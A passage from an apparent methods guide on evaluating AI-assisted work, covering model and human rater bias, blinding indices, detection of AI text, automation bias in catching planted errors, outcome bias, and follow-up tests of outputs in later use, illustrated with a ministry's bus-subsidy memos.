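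Any two of the model's ten runs correlated at about 0.98, so averaging them removed the small random variation between them. But if the model misapplies a criterion in one run, it will probably do so in every run, so ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten raters.

Self-preference was a danger in this study because the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the grader was also an OpenAI model, and 64% of the participants who used the assistant pasted in a full copy of text it had written. The researchers also had two other companies' models grade the emails. The estimated benefit of AI was somewhat larger with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and somewhat smaller with Google's Gemini Flash 3.0. The narrowing of the education gap hardly changed. An independent researcher, blinded to the study arms, tried three other model-based grading methods, including one that ranked emails against each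 other instead of scoring them, and got similar results. A preference for OpenAI's text is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding.

All these graders might still prefer AI writing in general, as the two models that scored research proposals in the previous section seemed to. Only the human graders can test for that. The two students marked 117 emails, drawn from both arms and both education groups, and their average marks had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's. That is very high, but a correlation can miss a bonus that goes to only one arm. Suppose blinded people and a model score the same sample of the ministry's memos:

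| Average score | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6.8 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Model rater | 7.4 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The model scores both arms higher than the human raters do, by 0.6 points with AI and 0.2 without it, which more than doubles the apparent benefit of AI. If the scores otherwise matched exactly and had a standard deviation of 1 within each arm, the correlation between human and model scores would still be 0.98.

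With only sixty memos, the ministry can have people score all of them and use a model as an extra check. For thousands of memos, it could have a model score everything and people score a random sample from each arm, large enough to detect a bias as big as the benefit it hopes to find.

A model rater should also be blinded. It may have learned people's dislike of AI-assisted work from its training text, or it may react to a label in some other way, so its instructions should not mention which memos had AI help. The ministry can easily test whether labels change the model's scores by having it score the same memo in separate sessions, once with no label, once labelled as AI-assisted and once labelled as unaided. If each session starts afresh, the model will not remember the memo as a person would.

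## Testing whether raters could tell

The ministry never told its raters which memos had AI help, but they may have worked it out anyway. It can check by asking them after the clerk has locked the scores. Each rater looks at every memo again, guesses whether the analyst had AI, and explains the guess. Raters can also answer "don't know".

Raters should be asked to guess whether AI assisted only after they have rated all the memos, because the question can change how they read. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 readers, nearly all with good knowledge of language models. They told about half the readers whether a person, a model or both had written each abstract, and asked the rest to guess. The guessers looked for odd phrases and small errors that might reveal the source, while the informed readers paid more attention to whether the abstract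 reported actual results. Raters who expect to guess after every memo may start looking for similar clues.

The ministry should also begin with an open question, such as "What do you think this study was comparing?" A rater who mentions AI without prompting may well have had it in mind while scoring.

### Bang's blinding index

The biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a simple way to summarise such guesses in 2004. For each arm:

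index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means that every guess was right, and −1 that every guess was wrong. Suppose raters judge 100 AI-assisted outputs and 100 unassisted ones:

| Outputs | Guessed AI | Guessed no AI | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 assisted | 50 | 20 | 30 | (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30 |
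| 100 unassisted | 30 | 40 | 30 | (40 − 30) / 100 = 0.10 |

Raters recognised the assisted outputs noticeably more often than they mistook them for unassisted ones, but did only a little better than chance with the unassisted outputs. If the guesses are independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.15 to 0.45 for assisted outputs and −0.06 to 0.26 for unassisted ones. The second interval includes zero, so that result could be luck.

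Researchers often call blinding good if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or less strictly between −0.3 and 0.3. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) call these limits ad hoc in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* and recommend reporting the index with its interval. It also helps to compare the two rows of the table, because a dislike of AI can bias the comparison of assisted and unassisted outputs only through the difference in how often raters suspected AI. They suspected it in 50% of the assisted outputs and 30% of the unassisted ones, a gap of 20 points.

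One arm's index can therefore mislead on its own. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who got real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who got a sham treatment also thought it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Because both groups believed almost the same thing, their beliefs can explain little of any difference in their outcomes. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* counts blinding as successful in such cases, because patients' guesses hardly depend on which treatment they got.

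*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that "don't know" answers may come from caution rather than ignorance. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* describes a Swiss trial of a manual back treatment in which one of three assessors answered "I do not know" every time. The ministry can ask such a rater which way they lean. It should also calculate the index for each rater separately, since an average can hide one person who recognises nearly every assisted memo.

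### What a small test can miss

Raters who guess right half the time, as in the small check by Si and colleagues, may still be able to tell whether AI assisted. If a rater gets 10 out of 20 right, the exact 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 27% to 73%. The interval is this wide because a rater with a true accuracy of 73% would get 10 or fewer right in about one test in forty, and a rater with a true accuracy of 27% would get 10 or more right equally rarely.

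Such a test will also usually miss a moderate ability to tell whether AI assisted. By the usual statistical standard, a rater must get at least 15 out of 20 right to show they are better than chance. Someone who is right 65% of the time would do that in only about a quarter of tests.

About 100 guesses narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either way, and about 400 guesses narrow it to 5. Two raters guessing on sixty memos produce 120 guesses, but these provide less information than 120 independent ones, because each rater has habits and both see the same cues in each memo. The ministry could cheaply add people who guess but don't score.

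### How well people recognise AI work

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to label English non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-written. Half of the 300 articles were written by AI. Four people who didn't use language models for writing labelled a first batch of 60. They marked 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, and were confident in their answers. Five people who often wrote with language models labelled all 300, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. They noticed words that AI often uses, such as "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and quotations that all sounded alike.

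The five readers were less reliable individually than by majority vote. In the last batch, the researchers told the AI to avoid the signs these readers had said they looked for. One reader missed all 30 AI articles, but the majority vote was still right every time.

Subject experts can't necessarily tell when a text was written with AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, covers one in which spine surgeons could not tell AI-written application statements from human ones, and another in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts. A policy expert on the ministry's panel might do no better, but one who writes with a chatbot every day might spot most of the assisted memos. The ministry should ask raters about their own AI use, but only after they have finished scoring.

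Tests with purely AI-written text may not predict how well raters recognise the work of human-AI teams, but in one study raters attributed both to AI at similar rates. Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024, *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*) had 1,250 Americans write short creative texts, 309 of them with access to a chatbot. Raters who knew that some texts might come from AI guessed "AI" for 59% of the texts people wrote with a chatbot, 61% of ChatGPT's own and 37% of those by people working alone. The raters had no "don't know" option, so these figures give an index of 0.19 for assisted texts and 0.26 for unassisted ones. Assisted texts were taken for AI almost as often as ChatGPT's own, perhaps because many writers changed little of what the chatbot gave them.

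More editing should make recognition harder. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews evidence that human editing disrupts automatic detectors more than switching to a different AI model does. Text that a person wrote and AI then edited can also be hard to recognise. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), one classifier distinguished human text from AI-generated text with 93.4% accuracy, but human text from AI-edited text with only 69.8%. Another detector, EditLens, reached 93.1% on the edited text, so that text still contained detectable traces of AI.

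Writers may also hide AI use better if they expect someone to look for it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges saw pairs of texts, one by an AI-assisted writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 pairs. So when the ministry tells its analysts about the blinding, it should not mention that raters will later guess whether AI assisted.

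### Models as raters are rarely blind

Today's models recognise AI text much better than most people do. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models single texts without web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written ones. When people retold a model's story ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, while the other models in that comparison did so 30% to 80% of the time.

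A ministry that uses a current model as an extra rater should therefore assume the model can often tell which memos had AI help, even without labels. The model's scores may still be unbiased, but this makes it more important to compare them with human scores in each arm. The ministry can also check its clean-up before the raters start by asking a model to guess which arm each cleaned memo came from. If the model does no better than chance over enough memos, human raters probably won't either, unless they know the analysts.

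### A heart-scan trial that measured its blinding

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested blinding on a much larger scale. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart ultrasound studies to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Each study came with a first estimate from either an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound scans), chosen at random, which the cardiologist could correct. To make the AI's work look like a sonographer's, the researchers had it trace the heart's outline in just one beat, although it could have traced every beat.

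After each study, the cardiologists guessed whether the AI or a sonographer had made the first estimate. They were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% and unsure 43.4%. The counts give an index of 0.07 for the AI's estimates and 0.09 for the sonographers' (the article's text swaps these two values). Because there were so many guesses, the intervals are narrow, and both lie between 0.04 and 0.12. The cardiologists could therefore tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but the blinding was good by the usual limits.

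They changed the first estimate by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI cases and 27.2% of the sonographer cases. He and colleagues also split the average size of the change, in percentage points, by what the cardiologist had guessed:

| Cardiologist's guess | First estimate by AI | First estimate by sonographer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| Sonographer | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| Unsure | 1.85 | 3.56 |

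The AI's estimates needed less correction in every row, so leniency from cardiologists who recognised the AI probably doesn't explain the whole result. But most of the AI's advantage was in the "unsure" row, and the cardiologists guessed after making their corrections. If an estimate needed almost no correction, they may have had little to base a guess on. So within a row, the two columns may not cover similar cases, even though the researchers assigned the estimates at random.

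### When good work leads to correct guesses

The same problem affects any guess raters make after judging the work. Suppose the ministry's memos contain no recognisable sign of AI, but the raters believe AI writes well. They then guess "AI" for every memo they scored 7 or higher and "no AI" for the rest. If 60% of the assisted memos and 40% of the unassisted ones scored that high, the raters are right 60% of the time in both arms, and both indexes are 0.20. The scores are still unbiased, because the raters based their guesses on the scores.

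The opposite belief, that AI writing is shallow, can hide a real failure of blinding. Raters who hold it would guess "AI" for the weakest memos. If AI improved the memos, many of those guesses would be wrong. They could cancel out correct guesses based on style and leave an index near zero.

Medical researchers have long disagreed about whether patients guess their treatment because it works or report better results because they guessed it, and *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* describes the question as unresolved. Because of this uncertainty, CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomized trials, stopped requiring researchers to report whether blinding had succeeded.

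Patients can guess which treatment they received before they know how it turned out. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* covers two fertility-procedure trials that randomly assigned women to guess either early or late. A rater can't guess whether AI assisted with a memo before seeing how good it is, because reading the memo reveals both its style and its quality.

The reasons raters give for their guesses can help interpret the results. Someone who doesn't know which arm each output came from can sort the reasons into signs of AI, such as "that chatbot tone", and judgments of quality, such as "the best one in the pile". If nearly all the correct guesses rest on quality, they are weak evidence of bias. But people don't always know why they made a guess, and a reason like "it reads very smoothly" fits both categories.

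The ministry can also compare scores within one arm according to what raters guessed. If assisted memos that raters took for AI work average 6.5 and the other assisted memos 7.1, the raters may have penalised suspected AI, or the weaker memos may have looked more like AI. Comparing two raters who scored the same memo but guessed differently rules out the second explanation. Bohren and colleagues did something similar. From each score, they subtracted the average score that raters who had not been asked to guess gave the same text. After this adjustment, texts scored about 0.11 points lower out of 10 when a rater guessed "AI" than when a rater guessed "human". Even this gap doesn't prove a penalty, since a rater who disliked a text may have guessed "AI" for that reason.

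Random labels solve this problem, as in the experiments on the disclosure penalty. The ministry could give about twenty memos to a separate group of raters. A computer would label each memo at random as the work of an analyst with or without AI, so some labels would be false. *Know Your Author* used this design with two short pieces of AI-written fiction, which readers saw labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or unlabelled. The ministry would need ethical approval for the deception, would have to explain it to the raters afterwards, and should keep these scores out of the main result.

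### How much could the guesses have changed the result?

Even if raters could partly tell, the main result may still be sound. If suspicion changes a score by the same amount in both arms, a rough estimate of the bias is:

bias = effect of suspicion × (share suspected with AI − share suspected without AI)

Suppose the random labels show that raters score an output 0.45 points lower when they believe AI was involved, and the raters' guesses match the earlier table. The bias is then −0.45 × (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.09 points. If the trial found that AI raised scores by 0.30 points, the corrected gain is 0.30 − (−0.09) = 0.39 points.

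The ministry should also test less convenient assumptions, such as that every rater who answered "don't know" in fact leaned towards the correct answer. Raters would then have suspected AI in 80% of the assisted memos and 30% of the unassisted ones. With the same penalty, the bias would grow to about −0.23 and the corrected gain to about 0.53. If raters instead *favoured* suspected AI work by 0.45 points, the real gain would be only about 0.08. To produce the whole 0.30-point gain, they would have had to favour it by 0.6 points. The ministry can judge whether that is plausible, bearing in mind that the gain also has a margin of error.

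In the experiment by Bohren and colleagues, raters suspected AI about 22 percentage points more often when the writer had used a chatbot. If suspicion lowered a score by 0.11 points, this would shift the comparison by less than 0.03 points, while access to a chatbot raised creativity scores by 0.50. Raters can therefore recognize AI use well above chance and still bias the comparison only slightly, if their suspicions barely change their scores.

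The formula relies on guesses that raters made after scoring. It overstates the bias if they guessed "AI" because a memo was good, and can understate it if they guessed "AI" because a memo was weak. Dropping the raters or memos with correct guesses is no better, because it would leave the assisted memos that look least like AI work, and AI may also have contributed least to those.

### When raters suspect everyone

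Raters may suspect AI even in work by people who never used it. Akpinar and colleagues used human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, yet readers who had to guess thought AI had written or edited 18 of the 32. They also suspected AI in 22 of the 33 abstracts that a model had edited, but in only 13 of the 33 that it had written entirely. The model was small and is now old, so this is weak evidence about how recognisable current AI writing is.

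Raters may give work a lower score because they suspect AI wrote it, whether or not they are right. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to rate real application essays and say how likely it was that AI wrote each one. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected more, even after the researchers adjusted for a model's assessment of quality and for whether an AI detector had flagged the essay. Being flagged by the detector made no clear difference to the ratings. The programme had banned AI, so the officers had a reason to mark suspected essays down, but applicants they wrongly suspected could lose points too.

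If raters suspect AI equally often in both arms, the penalty lowers both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The penalty still matters if the ministry wants to know how many memos meet a fixed standard, because it could push good memos below the pass mark.

Raters may also suspect AI use more often in one arm than in the other. One of Akpinar's readers first thought a human-written abstract was the work of a non-native English speaker, then decided that it might be AI. If AI smooths such writers' English in the assisted arm, raters might suspect these writers of using AI mainly in the unassisted arm, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

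The subject of the work also affects how often people suspect AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers. Reviewers raised AI authorship in 35.1% of the reviews of books about generative AI, compared with 5.7% for gardening books. Some cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow. A memo about bus subsidies will probably make raters think of AI less than one about AI policy. But the ministry's two arms work from the same documents, so the topic alone shouldn't make raters suspect one arm more.

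## Finding errors that the final output does not show

Even perfectly blinded raters judge only the memo, and careless work can produce a good memo. Suppose four of the ministry's analysts hand in sound memos on the bus subsidy. One copied a passenger figure that the AI had invented, and noticed it two minutes before the deadline. Another reached the right recommendation only because two mistakes in the AI's table cancelled out. A third never checked the AI's figures against the source documents, but the figures happened to be correct. The fourth pasted a confidential contract with a bus company into a public chatbot.

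All four memos deserve their high scores. But the same habits could produce a bad memo next week, and pasting the contract may already have caused harm. The ministry would want to know about all four cases, but it could not learn about any of them from blind scores.

### Errors introduced and errors caught

A simple model shows what the scores leave out:

final error rate = rate of errors introduced × share not caught

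Suppose analysts working alone introduce a serious error into 4% of memos and catch half of these errors before handing in the memos. Suppose also that analysts with AI start from drafts with more errors but catch nearly all of them.

| | Introduced | Caught | Final error rate | If catching falls by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 4% | 50% | 4% × 0.5 = 2% | 4% × 0.6 = 2.4% |
| Human-AI team | 20% | 90% | 20% × 0.1 = 2% | 20% × 0.2 = 4% |

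The AI-assisted and unassisted arms both finish with a 2% error rate, so blind scores can't distinguish them. If a tighter deadline or a less experienced analyst lowers the share of errors caught by ten percentage points in each arm, the AI-assisted arm's error rate doubles to 4%, while the unassisted arm's rises only to 2.4%. The increase is five times as large in the AI-assisted arm because that arm introduces five times as many errors.

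A better AI system could lead to worse memos, because people may check less carefully when they rarely find errors. If the system introduced errors into only 10% of memos and analysts still caught 90% of them, 1% of the final memos would contain errors. If analysts caught only 70%, the rate would be 3%.

Some real review processes depend heavily on reviewers catching errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If the reviewers added no errors, they caught about 88% of the existing ones. If they had caught 78% instead, the rate would have fallen only to about 14%, nearly twice as high. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

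### What a run without failures can show

A trial may contain no serious errors at all, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each output has a probability *p* of a serious error, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

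By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 outputs without a failure. At that rate, a ministry that writes 2,000 memos a year would send out about 20 with a serious error. Each arm of the ministry's trial has only thirty memos, so even if none contained a serious error, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

Comparing two low error rates takes far more outputs. The ministry would need about 1,900 memos in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.4% and 4% at the usual significance level. Raters will also miss some errors that are discovered only after delivery.

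### Planting errors to see who catches them

Researchers can put errors into an AI's suggestions, instead of waiting for rare ones to occur, and count how many of those errors people accept. Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

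Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 American primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four drafts contained serious errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

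In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Because 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors, about 15% of all the replies would have gone out with a serious error. That figure depends on how many errors the researchers planted, so it doesn't predict the rate in a real clinic. Real drafts still need checking. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI drafts often included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

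The physicians in Biro's experiment might have missed just as many errors in drafts by a colleague. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that isolates the effect of the errors by giving a control group the same AI without them. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

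Blinded graders gave an average score of 84.9% to physicians who received only correct AI recommendations and 73.3% to those who received some faulty ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations were faulty, so if their other cases suffered no harm, the loss on the affected cases would be about 28 points. The blind scores reflected errors that reached the final answers, but they couldn't show whether a physician who answered correctly had spotted the AI's error or never looked at its advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether partly faulty advice is worse than none.

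Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people who could consult a chatbot with people who could not. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions on which a quick first answer is often wrong. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer, so asking analysts how sure they are would be a poor way to find errors.

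### Which errors people catch

The share of errors that people catch depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's suggestions but had prepared them by hand. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%. An analyst checking a memo on bus subsidies might likewise notice a mistyped number but miss that the memo compares towns that were never similar.

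People also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own rating unchanged.

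Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can make that answer harder to reject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that 46 physicians' accuracy on questions about skin disease rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw an AI's answers and the sources it cited. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A blind score of the final answers would show only the net improvement.

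In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, this is a reason not to treat citations in a memo as proof that somebody checked them.

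### Who catches them

Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

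Attitudes to AI also seem to matter. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those who were more sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have been better checkers for some other reason. Even so, a trial that recruits volunteers who are keen on AI could easily find a lower catch rate than staff across a whole ministry would achieve with the same tool.

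Paying people for accuracy had different effects in different experiments. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined a 20-cent reward with immediate feedback on each answer, people rejected faulty advice 42% of the time instead of 20%. The feedback, which analysts seldom get on a memo, may have mattered more than the money because it showed people that the chatbot could be wrong.

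How people think about the tool may also matter. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people primed to think about how a writing assistant works accepted more ungrammatical suggestions than those primed to think about what it does, and their finished letters contained more errors. Some participants accepted a faulty suggestion and then deleted the mistake, so their finished letters showed no trace of it.

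The ministry could run its own planted-error test, separately from the main trial and never on memos that a minister will use. Each analyst would get a summary of the source documents containing five errors of different kinds. A computer would randomly label half the summaries as written by AI and the rest as written by a colleague. Someone who can't see the labels would count how many of the five errors reached each memo. If analysts passed on more errors from the "AI" summaries, that would be evidence of automation bias. If they passed on equally many from both, the ministry would have a more general problem with checking. The analysts would need an explanation afterwards, as raters would if they were given false labels.

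This test estimates only the share of errors caught. To learn how many errors the AI introduces in normal use, the ministry would have to keep and check the AI's drafts.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

The ministry may learn about a near-miss and still draw the wrong lesson, because people tend to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of the patients who had it. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

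The students knew the odds the physician had faced, so they learned nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, some with the patient making the decision instead of the physician. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 people who said the outcome should not count gave higher ratings after a success.

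Because of this bias, people usually judge a near-miss favorably. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

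The effect depends on how people see the event. Later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, summarised in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. A manager who hears about the invented passenger figure could rightly say that the analyst's checking worked, but the figure also passed every earlier check and nearly reached the minister. The incident is evidence both that the analyst catches errors and that the AI introduces them, and a manager who remembers only the good memo will notice neither.

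### When the result is enough

A manager might reply that the ministry exists to produce good memos, and that people can easily end up following rules about how to write them without making the memos better. This is a strong objection. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are reasonable evidence when an evaluator knows little about what the decision-maker knew, or when the evaluator can learn from a series of similar decisions. If the ministry produces thousands of routine letters, finds mistakes within days and can fix them easily, it may only need to measure the final error rate. It would have little reason to prefer a team that introduces few errors to one that introduces many and reliably catches them.

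Following the AI without checking can also be sensible, as Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) notes about well-defined tasks on which AI is more accurate than people. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Assuming people relied on it to the same extent, the chatbot only needed to be right more than about 37.5% of the time for access to raise average accuracy.

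Human checking can make the result worse than the AI's own. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications. By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time, and those with an AI that was 85% accurate on its own were right 74.4% of the time. To do that much worse than the AI, the recruiters using it must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. Collins doubts that all of the experiment's findings would replicate, but sees the recruiters' weak performance as part of a familiar pattern.

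The simple model leaves out such mistakes. A fuller version adds the errors that reviewers create:

final error rate = *i*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *i*)*f*

Here *i* is the rate of errors introduced, *c* is the share caught, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. If similar reviewers acted on every objection and the AI were wrong 5% of the time, their review would raise the error rate to 0.05 × 0.56 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 12.3%. The review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. A planted-error test that also includes correct suggestions can therefore show whether a check is useful.

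The manager's argument fails when the harm isn't in the output. If a confidential contract has leaked, the ministry has broken its promise to the bus company however good the memo is, and scoring more memos won't reveal the leak. The argument also fails when conditions change. A final error rate of 2% from a trial with experienced analysts and 75 minutes per memo is a poor guide to the error rate in the week before a budget. It is a worse guide for a team that relies on catching errors than for one that rarely makes them.

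Rare but serious errors are the hardest case. Suppose a rule requires analysts to compare every figure with its source, which takes ten minutes per memo, and the manager wants to drop the rule because the check has found nothing in 300 memos. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of memos could contain an error that the check would catch. At that rate, the ministry would spend about 17 hours of checking for each error it found. That is probably too much for spelling mistakes, but reasonable for errors in a figure used to decide whether a town keeps its buses.

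## Following the outputs into later use

Some faults in a memo show up only when somebody tries to act on it. A rater may give high marks to a plan for more evening buses, but the official who has to arrange them soon finds that the memo has no estimate of how many drivers the plan requires.

Researchers can look for such faults by adding a second phase. They give each output to a new person who doesn't know whether AI helped to make it, ask that person to use or build on it, and measure the result. Raters who score the second person's work can be blind too, and their blinding may even be more secure, since the second person's writing hides many of the cues in the original. But the second person may spend hours with the original and notice more than a rater would, so researchers should ask them at the end to guess whether AI was used.

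The ministry could randomly assign its sixty memos to sixty officials from another department, and give each official two hours to turn the memo into a plan with a budget and a timetable. It should score each plan and also record how long the official took and what they had to correct, because a capable official can turn a poor memo into a good plan, and the plan's score alone would then hide the memo's faults.

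### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up the team's earlier study, in which reviewers had found AI's research ideas more novel than people's. The team recruited language technology researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether it came from a person or AI. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method, because the study would otherwise have tested their own ideas.

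Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their work as short papers. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know whether an idea came from a human or an AI, judged the papers and the code. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after execution.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
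|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The "before" score for effectiveness is a prediction of how well the idea would work. It fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas, and the drop was significantly larger for AI ideas on all four measures. This doesn't prove that the AI ideas turned out worse. The difference between the two drops combines the AI ideas' lead on paper with their deficit after execution:

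1.83 = 1.17 (lead before) + 0.66 (deficit after)

The deficit of 0.66 was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. It was significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent, so the first analysis is safer. The study is therefore good evidence that readers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

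Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups the same average for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea, although researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, against 113). Another 23 researchers started but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One had an idea so vague that they had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues excluded that project. Excluding one project matters little here, but a follow-up study should normally count an unusable output as a failure, since its purpose is to detect such faults.

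The study did not test human-AI teams, because the AI system produced its ideas alone. People carried out all the ideas, but a researcher working with the AI might have thrown out the weak ones first. The system was also built on a model that is now old.

### Code that another developer has to change

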